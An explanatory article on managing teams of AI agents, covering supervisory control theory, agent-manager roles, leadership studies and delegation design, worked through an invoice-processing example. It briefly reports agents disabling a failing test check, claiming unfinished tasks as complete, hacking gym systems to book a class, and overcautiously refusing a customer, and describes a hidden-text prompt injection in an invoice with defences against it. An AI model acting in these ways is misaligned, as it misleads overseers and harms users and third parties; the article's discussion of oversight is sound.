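# Managing teams of AI agents: delegation, metrics, monitoring and accountability

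## What an AI agent team is and who manages it

Managing AI agents means deciding what a group of AI systems should work on, checking what they produce and taking responsibility for the results. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits, an agent can take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work, and some of those steps change things outside the conversation, such as a file or a customer's account. An agent team is several agents working on connected tasks under one person or organisation.

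Companies use agents in software development and customer support, and at least one large software company now hires people with the title "agent manager". People in the field still disagree about what the job involves and whether it is new.

### A team at work

Suppose an online shop has been charging some customers twice, and a developer there asks a team of agents to find and fix the fault. Her request goes to an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the work among the other agents and collects their results. The orchestrator has one agent search the payment logs, and that agent reports that every double charge followed a slow reply from the bank. A coding agent then edits the payment code, and a testing agent tests the edit. The tests fail, so the orchestrator sends the results to the coding agent, which revises the code. The tests pass on the second try, and the developer gets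 a short summary and a proposed change to approve.

A run is one agent's attempt at a task, from start to stop. The log-searching agent made one run, and the coding and testing agents made two each. Research papers call the sequence of steps within a run a trajectory. A trace is the stored record of a run. For the coding agent's first run, the trace would hold the instructions it received, the text the model produced, each file it opened, each command it ran, and the results and times. The developer will probably read the summary and skip the traces, since the summary takes a minute. But a model wrote the summary, and it may be wrong or incomplete. If the coding agent got the tests to pass by switching off the check that failed, the developer could find that out from the trace of its second run.

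The orchestrator does some of what a human team leader does. Armita Peymandoust, a senior vice president at Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, expects companies to adopt teams in which one orchestrator directs smaller specialist agents and a person supervises the whole team. Here, "manager" means that person; AI systems that act as managers belong under delegation.

### Supervisory control before language models

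People supervised machines that act on their own long before language models existed. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it carry them out and steps in when something goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, contributed much of the theory. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the history of his field from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers began with displays and controls, then modeled the operator and the machine as a single loop, and from about 1970 used computers to help operators make decisions and carry them out.

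Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) covers an example from that last period, underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors that a person controls from a distance. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do the work alone, so engineers split the job between person and computer. The operator of one experimental arm at MIT pressed buttons to record the commands for taking a nut off a bolt: grip, turn half a turn, pull. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm repeated the steps. Otherwise, it put the nut in a box and returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

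Sheridan breaks the supervisor's role into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the episode. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same five to AI agents, where teaching means configuring and prompting the agent.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, checked how well Sheridan's scheme fits by watching 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents. Each developer worked on a task from their own project for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. Teaching had largely merged into planning, because a plan in ordinary language is already an instruction that the agent can act on. Monitoring had split into watching the agent work, which developers sometimes skipped to do something else, and reviewing the finished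 work. When the review turned up a problem, they either prompted the agent again or fixed the code themselves. At the stage where Sheridan's supervisor learns, some developers wrote the lesson into a file to guide the agent in later tasks. Park and colleagues had explained Sheridan's scheme to the participants before asking for the diagrams, which may have made the drawings more like it, so the departures from the scheme are more persuasive than the matches.

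Reviewing probably became a separate stage because machines now make more of the choices. The arm at MIT only carried out a list of commands, whereas a coding agent gets a goal and picks the steps. *Symbiotic AI* (2025) describes this change as the end of the "command-and-control" model of computing. Where the plan leaves something out, the agent guesses, and one developer told Park and colleagues that such guesses become visible only at the review. The team then studied developers' discussions on Reddit and, in the first 30 threads, marked 366 passages about reviewing and 73 about monitoring. The gap is wide, though it reflects what people wrote about, which may differ from how they spend their hours.

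### Agent bosses, agent managers and AgentOps

The term "agent boss" comes from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), where it means anyone who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them to get more done. Microsoft expected every employee to become one. In its survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 36 percent of leaders but only 21 percent of employees could see managing agents becoming part of their own or their team's work within five years. Microsoft also found that 28 percent of managers were considering hiring "AI workforce managers" to lead mixed teams of people and agents.

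Other writers also compared managing AI to leading people. Fisher and Touzani (2025) pointed out that someone using several AI models has to decide which model gets which task, delegate the work and review the output, much like someone running a team. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized companies for teaching staff to get more out of AI but not to lead it. It warned that agents are good enough that people may relax their judgment when they should be sharpening it.

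In *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* that February, Srinivasan and Wei (2026) made the narrower proposal that companies create a dedicated role, the agent manager, for a leader responsible for how agents learn, collaborate, perform and work safely alongside people. They compare it to the product manager, a job that developed alongside the software industry. According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, a trade-press report on the article, the agent manager would set performance measures, check outputs for accuracy and bias, audit decisions against company policy and arrange retraining when an agent's behaviour drifts (changes gradually).

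Vivienne Wei works for Salesforce, and the article draws on Salesforce's own experience. Salesforce and Microsoft both sell agents, so both have an interest in customers believing that good management will control the risks, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

AgentOps, short for agent operations, refers more to a practice than to a person. The term is modelled on DevOps, the software industry's name for combining software development and operations. It covers deploying agents, recording what they do, spotting abnormal behaviour and keeping them up to date. IT departments do much of this work. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) recommends that IT give agents identities and permissions and manage them from introduction to retirement, as rigorously as it already manages people and applications.

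### A working day at Salesforce

Two Salesforce documents give a reasonable idea of the daily work of managing the Help Agent, which answers customers' support questions on the company's website. *Senior Agent Manager, Agentforce & Data 360* (2026), an advertisement for a job in Mexico City, lists the duties of someone who looks after the agent. *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the company's account of the agent's first ten months, describes how the staff who worked with it spent their time.

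The manager is mainly responsible for the resolution rate, which is roughly the share of cases the agent settles without a person. She keeps scorecards that track this rate and the most common problems. Salesforce's scorecards also track how often the agent escalates, or hands a conversation to a person. When the agent handles a type of question badly, somebody has to read conversations to find out why. Emily Winslow, a director on the project, spent hours each day reading transcripts in the early weeks.

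The staff often correct the agent by changing its instructions. After it recommended a competitor's product to a customer, they told it not to discuss competitors, but it then refused to help a customer connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams. They replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. Other errors came from the documents the agent used. When a customer asked about a recent software update, the agent cited release notes from 2018. This was one of the problems that led the staff to remove old articles, including any that had gone unused for a year.

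The rest of the job would be familiar to many office workers. The manager makes the case for new agent skills to product managers and engineers, plans content and reports to executives.

Salesforce has a team of agent managers for this one agent, each responsible for particular product lines, which differs from the popular picture of one manager overseeing many agents. By mid-2025, Salesforce reported that the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week with a resolution rate of around 85 percent, though this is the company's own figure for a product it sells.

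### How many organisations use agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people from 4 May to 8 June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22 percent, about the same as before. Roughly two in ten of all respondents, and 31 percent of those at the larger organisations, reported scaling coding agents.

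McKinsey defines an agent much as above, as a system built on a large general-purpose AI model that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. However, the percentages count organisations with agents of any kind and do not show how many run agents in teams.

Microsoft reports that the number of active agents on Microsoft 365 grew fifteenfold between March 2025 and March 2026, and eighteenfold in large enterprises. The threshold is low, since an agent counts as active if a person uses it on one day or it completes one autonomous run within 28 days.

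Management practice seems to lag behind. Microsoft also surveyed 20,000 workers who use AI and identified the most advanced 16 percent. Even in that group, only 26 percent said their team had documented, repeatable agent workflows, handoffs to people and quality standards, compared with 19 percent of the other respondents.

### Is it a new discipline?

Srinivasan and Wei treat agent management as an occupation in its own right, as does the consultancy Sogeti. In Sogeti's example, an agent approves a refund that breaks a subtle policy. The business side complains, the IT department shrugs and data scientists go through the logs. Nobody is responsible for the agent's performance the way a sales manager is responsible for a sales target, so Sogeti wants to give someone that job. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, also expect traditional management frameworks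 to fail, and they describe an agent as both a tool and a worker. But they want IT, HR, finance and operations to govern agents jointly, which does not obviously require a new profession.

The comparison with product managers can count against the proposal, because it suggests that an agent is one more product. Product managers already decide what a piece of software should do next, track its performance and argue with engineers over priorities, and most of the duties in the Salesforce advertisement are similar. The company asks applicants for six years' experience in a field such as product management, service delivery or software development, and likens the post to that of a service delivery manager, who runs a human support team. The reply, as PYMNTS summarises it, is that agents behave less like fixed software and more like workers who adapt. They meet cases nobody planned for, and their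 behaviour can drift between releases.

Software developers have reason to see managing a team of agents as senior engineering. Park and colleagues observed mostly working developers, and required at least three years' experience so that participants could judge an agent's output critically. Much of what these participants and the developers on Reddit described is ordinary work for a senior engineer: settling the architecture, breaking a job into small pieces, listing the files that nobody may touch, and reading the code that comes back. The comparison fits coding agents best. Someone judging whether a support agent gave a customer the right refund needs to know the refund policy, but may not need to read code.

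AI could also take over the manager's job. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) defines supervision as one party, "usually a human operator", overseeing and guiding an agent, which allows for a supervisor that is not human. Some of the developers on Reddit had already handed over part of the checking. One had Claude, Anthropic's model, write a plan and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, criticise it, back and forth until they agreed. If agents come to do most of the reviewing as well, agent management may last only a few years as a job. Sogeti disagrees, arguing that the role is durable because autonomy grows faster than oversight. That argument works if AI checkers remain worse than people, or if a person has to answer for the outcome whoever did the checking, but neither condition is certain.

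The dispute is also about whether existing theory covers the work, since a body of knowledge can survive after a job title disappears. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* compares the assumptions behind the obvious candidates. Sheridan had physical systems in mind, where it is clear whether the machine did the right thing. Management theory deals with human subordinates, whose understanding a manager can check by talking to them. Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about getting someone else to act on one's behalf, assumes parties who pursue their own interests under a contract. AI agents match none of these descriptions exactly, but Park and colleagues could still describe what developers do by rearranging Sheridan's scheme.

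## How managing agents differs from managing people

People who lead human teams well also tend to lead AI agents well, at least in the laboratory. This is the best evidence so far that the two jobs have something in common. The jobs differ mostly in aspects that were missing from the laboratory, such as what agents remember and how they fail.

### Leading people and agents in a laboratory

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six teams of human followers and six teams of AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. About half the leaders started with people and the rest with agents.

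Each team had one leader and three followers. They worked on a type of puzzle that psychologists call a hidden profile, where no member has enough information to solve it alone. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus it had. Each member received eight clues, half of them private. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, by text chat, so the leader had to get their clues from them before time ran out. The leader then divided 100 percent among five possible answers, because the clues sometimes left several equally likely. The closer these percentages came to the correct ones, the higher the score.

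The researchers randomly assigned leaders to several human teams in turn, so a leader whose teams kept doing well had probably caused the success. Leaders' results with human teams had a correlation of 0.67 with their results leading agents, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. A few puzzles measure skill imprecisely, which lowers the correlation, and a standard correction for this raised it to 0.81. Some leaders may have done well with both because they were good at puzzles or typed quickly. The researchers had tested such skills beforehand, and accounting for them reduced the corrected correlation to 0.69, so they explain only part of the link.

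Successful leaders behaved similarly with people and with agents. They asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" more often, while the number of words they wrote made no clear difference. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion tended to get better results in human teams, but this link was much weaker with agents. Some leaders reported that strong human followers were better to work with, because they filtered the information and occasionally suggested a way to approach the puzzle.

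The same people tended to do well at both tasks, but the correlation does not show that experience with one improves the other, or that a good manager of people will run a team of agents well for a year. The followers in the experiment only held clues and answered questions. They had no files to damage and no finished work for the leader to review. Weidmann and colleagues say the next step is to compare the test with leadership in real workplaces. They first circulated the study as a working paper, without peer review.

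Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, make a broader case for similarity, arguing that old lessons about managing people still have much to offer. Their main example is the orchestrator in Claude Research, an Anthropic product for complex research questions. Anthropic advised giving each agent a clear objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and some boundaries, which Schneier and Sanders compare to a training manual on delegation. The comparison is fair, but the manager in this example is itself an AI, so the example is weaker evidence for what a person should do.

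Managing agents and managing people involve similar problems. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) predicts that organisations that use agents will still face questions such as who holds the relevant knowledge, who can override a decision and who signs it off. According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), groups of agents have to divide and coordinate work much as people do, but without the social ties that sustain human behaviour at work.

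### Copies, memory and speed

A company can immediately add as many agents as it needs. Copies of an agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so they are likely to share its mistakes. One employee who misreads the refund policy will give some customers the wrong refund, but if an agent misreads it, every copy may do the same. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's output. Copies therefore won't behave identically, but a manager can't assume their errors are unrelated.

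Copies of the same model are poor checkers of one another because they can share blind spots. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, two reviewers whose errors are unrelated would both miss only about one in a hundred, but two copies with the same blind spot could still miss one in ten. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different model, a fixed test or a person. But copies are easier to correct than a department of fifty people, since one change to their shared instructions reaches them all.

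An employee who learns that a client dislikes phone calls will probably remember it later that week, but an agent may start its next run with no memory of it unless the software around the model saves notes and supplies them again. The manager therefore has to make sure that corrections get written down, as some of the developers Park and colleagues observed did. Unlike an employee's memory, written notes aren't lost when someone resigns, but somebody has to keep them up to date.

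Much of what employees know about their workplace was never written down. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes how organisations depend on conventions that develop gradually and on informal talk that makes sense only to people who share the context. Employees pick these up by being there, but someone has to notice each convention and put it into words for an agent.

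Agents are also fast and never need rest, which moves the delays to other parts of the organisation. *Harder Than the Task* suggests that faster work may increase organisational difficulty. If an agent drafts forty contracts overnight, all forty wait in the morning for the one person who can sign them. The manager has to decide beforehand which work can go ahead without approval, especially since people can follow only a few agents at once. The manager also has to limit spending, because an employee who is stuck will usually ask for help or go home, but an agent can keep trying while the company pays for the computing. A 2026 column in The Irish Times warned that the resulting bills could reduce the savings.

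### Failure without warning

Agents can fail without any sign, according to the same column, whereas ordinary software often crashes or displays an error message. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a study in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't.

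People hide unfinished work too, but their managers usually have more ways to notice. A hesitant answer can be a warning, and managers learn over years of working together whose word is reliable. The tone of a language model's answer is a poor guide because, as Reid and colleagues point out, models often misstate how confident they should be. They also make up answers and lose track of long tasks.

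A manager can also infer less from an agent's past success than from a person's. An accountant who handles complicated tax returns can reasonably be assumed to be able to add up a column of figures. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of language models as "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, in a pattern unlike a person's. They also distinguish between succeeding at a task once and succeeding every time. A manager should therefore try an agent several times on each kind of task, and check the result itself (for example, whether the refund reached the customer's account) rather than rely on the agent's message about it.

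### Rewards and the principal-agent problem

Few managers would doubt that pay, promotion and the risk of dismissal affect how people work. In a Gartner survey of 1,622 people, reported in IT-Online's *HR leaders must evolve pay for performance* (2026), those who saw a strong link between pay and performance were up to 17 percent more productive than those who didn't, though this correlation doesn't prove that pay caused the difference.

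Managers can't rely on rewards or threats to motivate an agent. Schneier and Sanders recall that early users of ChatGPT seemed to get better answers when they offered the model a tip or threatened to punish it. No money changed hands. The offer was extra text in the prompt, and text can change a model's output whether or not the model has any use for a tip. Developers do train models with rewards, meaning numerical scores that reinforce the behaviour that earned them, but the company using the agent usually has no part in this training. Its managers can change the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, or switch to another model. Switching may remove a fault, but the prospect of being replaced won't reliably make the current model more careful.

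Rewards matter so much in management because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent, which here means whoever does the work, human or not. The agent knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. A homeowner, for example, can't see whether a builder has properly repaired the pipes behind a wall, and the builder may prefer to finish early. The homeowner can tie part of the payment to the result, specify in the contract what the builder may do, ask for regular reports or send an inspector.

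According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the principal-agent problem has the same structure when the agent is an AI, but the principal can't assume that the agent has interests of its own that the right incentives can align. An AI agent may instead have tendencies that differ from what the principal specified, either from the start or because its behaviour has drifted. This rules out performance-related pay as a way to manage the agent, but leaves contracts, reports and inspections.

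Limits may work better on agents than on people. An employer can forbid an employee to approve refunds above $100 but must rely on him to comply, whereas software can block the transaction. Inspection is also easier in one respect, since a trace can record every step without anyone objecting to the surveillance. But the manager still has less information than the agent, which may have opened two hundred files while the manager has read a one-page summary. The agent's reports are also less reliable if it can describe unfinished work as finished.

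A delegate can do harm even when it pursues exactly the goal it was given. The Irish Times mentions a case in Australia where an agent hacked into gym systems to get its user a place in a Pilates class, removing other people from the waiting list. A bonus for booking the class would not have prevented this. The user needed to set a limit that most people would never think to mention to a human assistant.

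### Checking what a subordinate has understood

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes an argument about how much a manager must spell out. It starts from the management writer Peter Drucker's view of delegation, in which the manager sets goals and constraints, leaves the subordinate alone and then assesses the result. This works with people because they learn the reasons behind a task through training and from their colleagues. The manager can also ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't.

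The paper claims that none of these channels is reliable with an AI agent. An agent hasn't grown into a profession or picked up the organisation's unwritten knowledge, and a conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards. The manager must therefore state the reasons before the agent starts work, in a document the paper calls a normative agenda. The agenda sets out the purpose of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a person.

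The paper illustrates this with the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence. The agent turns down meetings for sensible reasons, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor, so no single refusal looks wrong. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, because their requests arrive at short notice and conflict with older commitments. She considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this pattern.

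A manager can ask an agent whether students deserve priority and will probably get a thoughtful answer, but the agent may still fail to notice that it is neglecting them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites some evidence for this gap. Kilov and colleagues found that language models did well on tidy ethical examples but had trouble picking out the morally relevant details in a messy situation. The leaders in Weidmann and colleagues' experiment did well by asking agents questions, but they were asking for facts that the agents held.

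People can also agree with an instruction and then misunderstand it, so the difference is one of degree. But a manager can give an agent a hundred invented requests, change only whether the sender is a student, and see whether its decisions change, which would be impractical with an employee. The paper mentions trying out a draft agenda in simulations. Such a test shows how the agent acts, which a conversation with a person cannot do, but only in the cases that somebody thought to include.

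The claim about unwritten knowledge is strongest for local matters. Models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they can describe much of what supervisors generally owe their students. But a model won't have a local fact, such as a group's promise to send its funder a report by Thursday, unless someone provides it or gives the model access to the right document.

It is unclear how much a manager can state in advance. The agent has already turned students away by the time the head of the research group realises she should have written down her commitment to them. The paper accepts this and recommends a document that she revises as she reviews the agent's work, rather than a complete one at the outset. Many of the reasons will therefore become explicit after the first mistakes, which is tolerable for missed meetings but less so for work where a first mistake does serious damage.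 The paper also concedes that an organisation could keep a tidy agenda and hold regular reviews that change nothing. It does not cover teams whose agents negotiate with one another, so it is of limited use to their managers.

### Structures built for people

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. He expects this to clarify what the agents contribute and make people more willing to use them. The bank BNY calls some of its agents "digital employees", but its chief information officer, quoted in Fortune, says that the bank oversees them as rigorously as the rest of its technology and that people remain accountable.

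Calling an AI agent an employee may itself do harm. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, the managers found 18 percent fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for errors to individual people and 8 points more to the AI. Emma Wiles of Boston University led the research, according to Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

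The experiment also casts some doubt on Fuller's hope that the comparison makes people more willing to use agents, since Kropp, Bedard and Wiles say that the employee framing did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI. But the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that he was not advising companies to keep AI off the organisation chart, and he also wants agents to have clearly defined roles. A company could follow most of Fuller's advice without calling the agent a colleague.

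A deeper objection is that company structures may suit agents badly. Companies have departments partly because nobody can master every subject, and career ladders partly because people want to advance. An agent has no career, and one model can handle both law and marketing. Splitting that work between a legal agent and a marketing agent may just add a point where information gets lost. Schneier and Sanders report that Anthropic found teams of agents poorly suited to work in which every agent needs the same context.

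Herrmann observes that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, and employees fill the gaps with their own conventions. When a company applies its organisation chart and procedures to a team of agents, the agents don't get those conventions. An employee who knows that a rule makes no sense for a particular customer may quietly work around it, while an agent may apply it literally, as Salesforce's did when it refused to help a customer connect to Microsoft Teams.

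*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) takes a middle position. It treats organisational structure as a way to control what each member can do, which is useful whether the members are people or machines, but argues that machines must be able to work with the principles. This seems sensible, though it leaves open which human structures machines can work with. The experiment on the employee label doesn't answer this, because it measured how people reacted to a word, not how well agents worked under different structures.

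### Paying the managers of agents

Many companies base a manager's pay and seniority partly on how many people report to them. An Irish Times columnist asked human resources executives and specialists what should happen when agents replace those people. They all agreed that an existing manager who halved the human team and brought in several dozen agents would not take a pay cut, not least because the change would save the company money. Kit Krugman, chief people officer of the supply-chain software company Altana, thought companies would have to rethink pay altogether. She said one could argue that if everyone in a company manages agents, everyone has management responsibilities and should be paid for them.

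Employees who take on agents without having been managers seem to fare worse. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* describes people who now instruct agents, review their output and step in when something goes wrong, without a raise or a new title. One of them, Sinda Khenine, an engineer at the appliance maker Electrolux, also manages people. She finds that agents can be more demanding than people because she has to prepare them extensively and then keep deciding whether to run a task again.

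Khenine's experience is a reason to pay for the work, but the number of agents would be a bad way to measure it. Headcount is a rough guide to responsibility because salaries discourage companies from hiring too many people. Anyone can start ten more copies of an agent in a few minutes, so a company that paid by the agent would soon have a great many. Paying people for their skill with AI has a similar problem. Gartner's Kayla Velnoskey warned in an interview with IT-Online that it could weaken the link between results and rewards. Pay could instead depend on the value of the work and the damage a mistake would do. An engineer with two agents on a payment system might then earn more than a colleague with twenty that sort old files.

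## Delegating work to agents

Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day. Somebody has to match each one to its purchase order and delivery record, check that the amounts agree and prepare a payment. The accounts manager wants to give this work to a team of eight AI agents: an orchestrator, six workers and a checking agent. A person will still approve every payment above $5,000.

Before the agents start, the manager has to choose which tasks to hand over, divide them up and define what counts as finished. She also has to decide what the agents can access, how much money and time they may use, and when they must stop and ask. If she writes these decisions down, anyone can later compare this delegation record with what the agents did.

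### Choosing a task

Agents are easiest to manage when their results take little effort to check. According to Reid and colleagues, this is why agents work well in software development, where errors show up quickly. Legal work is harder to hand over because a qualified lawyer has to assess the result.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends weighing eleven properties of a task before delegating it. These include how easy the work is to check, how much damage a failure would do, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The framework covers delegation by both people and AI agents. An agent can draft an email with little supervision, but sending the email calls for more care.

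Parts of the same job can differ in how easily they can be checked and reversed. Software can easily check an invoice against its purchase order, and a wrong match does no harm until money leaves the account. A payment is much harder to reverse. The accounts manager can therefore leave the matching to the agents and keep her strictest controls for payments.

Other properties affect how to delegate rather than whether to. If a task needs a lot of background information, the agent will see more private data. If success is a matter of taste, as with a logo, a person has to give feedback along the way. Long or uncertain tasks need a plan that can change partway through. The remaining properties are the task's complexity, its cost, the tools and data it needs, and the legal or ethical limits on it. Tomašev and colleagues give no scores or cut-offs, so managers have to use their judgment.

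Some tasks are too simple to be worth delegating this carefully. If a phone bill is $40 every month, a software rule can pay it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking whether a fixed sequence of steps would be enough before using an agent that chooses its own steps.

### When a team does better than one agent

A team of agents often does no better than a single agent, and it needs more computing for the same number of successes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of test tasks and a way of organising the agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

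Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded on 35 percent of tasks and teams with an orchestrator on 63 percent, a relative improvement of 81 percent. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the best type of team and 17 percent for the worst.

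The traces suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could research news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all this in turn and didn't get far with any of it. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting.

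Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of team. The table shows their average success and the number of turns they took, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Success | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Each agent only hands in its result | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 26.1 |
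| Centralised | An orchestrator with each agent | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each agent, and some agents with each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Independent teams did worst because no agent compared the results before they were combined. Based on the traces, errors grew an estimated 17.2-fold in these teams and 4.4-fold in teams where an orchestrator checked the work. But in their finished work, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

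Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This is a rule of thumb at best, because their results include exceptions. On a set of office tasks, single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time, and decentralised teams still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34 percent of the time, yet adding an orchestrator made results worse. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed alone more often, so if the pattern holds, teams will help on fewer tasks.

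Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also found that single agents did as well as teams or better when both had the same budget for reasoning. The exception was a budget too small for any useful reasoning. They tested questions that require several facts in a row, and explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another. Then

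I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the original. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those conditions, or when they get more computing. The theorem also takes the available information as fixed, whereas the agents in the financial tests went looking for more.

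No experiment gives a best team size for every job. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) found that text processed per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but the total kept rising as agents were added. The measure also does not account for quality.

Processing an invoice is a short sequence of steps, like making the wall, so splitting it among six specialists would probably make it worse. But the invoices are mostly independent of one another, so the accounts manager has each worker process whole invoices, about 170 a day. The six workers are copies of the same agent. Having six lets the team process more invoices but doesn't make any single result more accurate.

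### Dividing the work and defining a finished result

An early mistake in dividing a task can spoil the work that follows. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors.

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only once you know how to verify the result, a rule they call contract-first decomposition. If a part is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, you keep dividing it until each piece can be verified with an available check. For example, "process this invoice correctly" is hard to verify, but software can test whether the supplier exists, the total matches the purchase order and the company has not already paid.

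This rule works well for invoices but less well for a logo, because dividing a logo into shapes and colours doesn't make it easier to judge. The whole can also fail even when every piece passes its own check, so Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the final output with the original request. In the invoice team, the checking agent compares each prepared payment with the original documents rather than with the worker's summary of them.

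The checking agent runs on a different model from the workers to reduce the chance that both miss the same errors. This only partly helps. Reid and colleagues report evidence from more than 350 models that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic and look for duplicate invoice numbers, leaving the checking agent to make judgments such as whether two differently worded descriptions refer to the same goods.

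The agents also need a fixed format for passing work to one another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would have seen that they were empty and asked for the details. The invoice workers fill in a similar form, with fields for the supplier, invoice number, purchase order, amount and bank account.

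### Access, limits and when to stop

An agent should have access only to what its task requires. Tomašev and colleagues say that when an agent passes part of its task to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. For high-stakes work, they recommend granting access only for the duration of the task, sometimes with a person's approval.

Narrow permissions also limit the harm if an outsider tricks the agent. An invoice could contain hidden text telling the agent to pay a different bank account. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because an attacker without access to the payment system gets an agent with access to misuse it. The invoice workers can read but not change supplier records, and the payment software accepts only bank accounts already on file.

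Reid and colleagues recommend separating duties, as companies do with staff, so that nobody can both initiate and approve an important action. The worker agents prepare payments and the checking agent approves or rejects them. Only the payment software can send money, and it enforces the $5,000 rule regardless of the agents' instructions.

Each invoice should have its own limits on money and time, in addition to the daily limits, because one difficult invoice could otherwise use up the day's budget. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to exceed their budgets often, since the cost of a complex task is hard to predict. They also warn that agents that are barely capable of a task can keep passing it back and forth. The manager can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and sending the invoice to a person if the last one fails.

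She also has to say explicitly when an agent must stop. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. They think this zone is wide in current AI systems, which tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. The invoice agents may therefore need a rule to stop if, for example, a supplier's bank details changed the day before a large payment.

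The response to a failure should depend on whether anyone can undo the damage. If a worker can't read an invoice, the orchestrator can give it to another worker, but if a payment may have gone to the wrong account, the team should stop and call a person. However, people who get too many requests for approval may approve them without looking.

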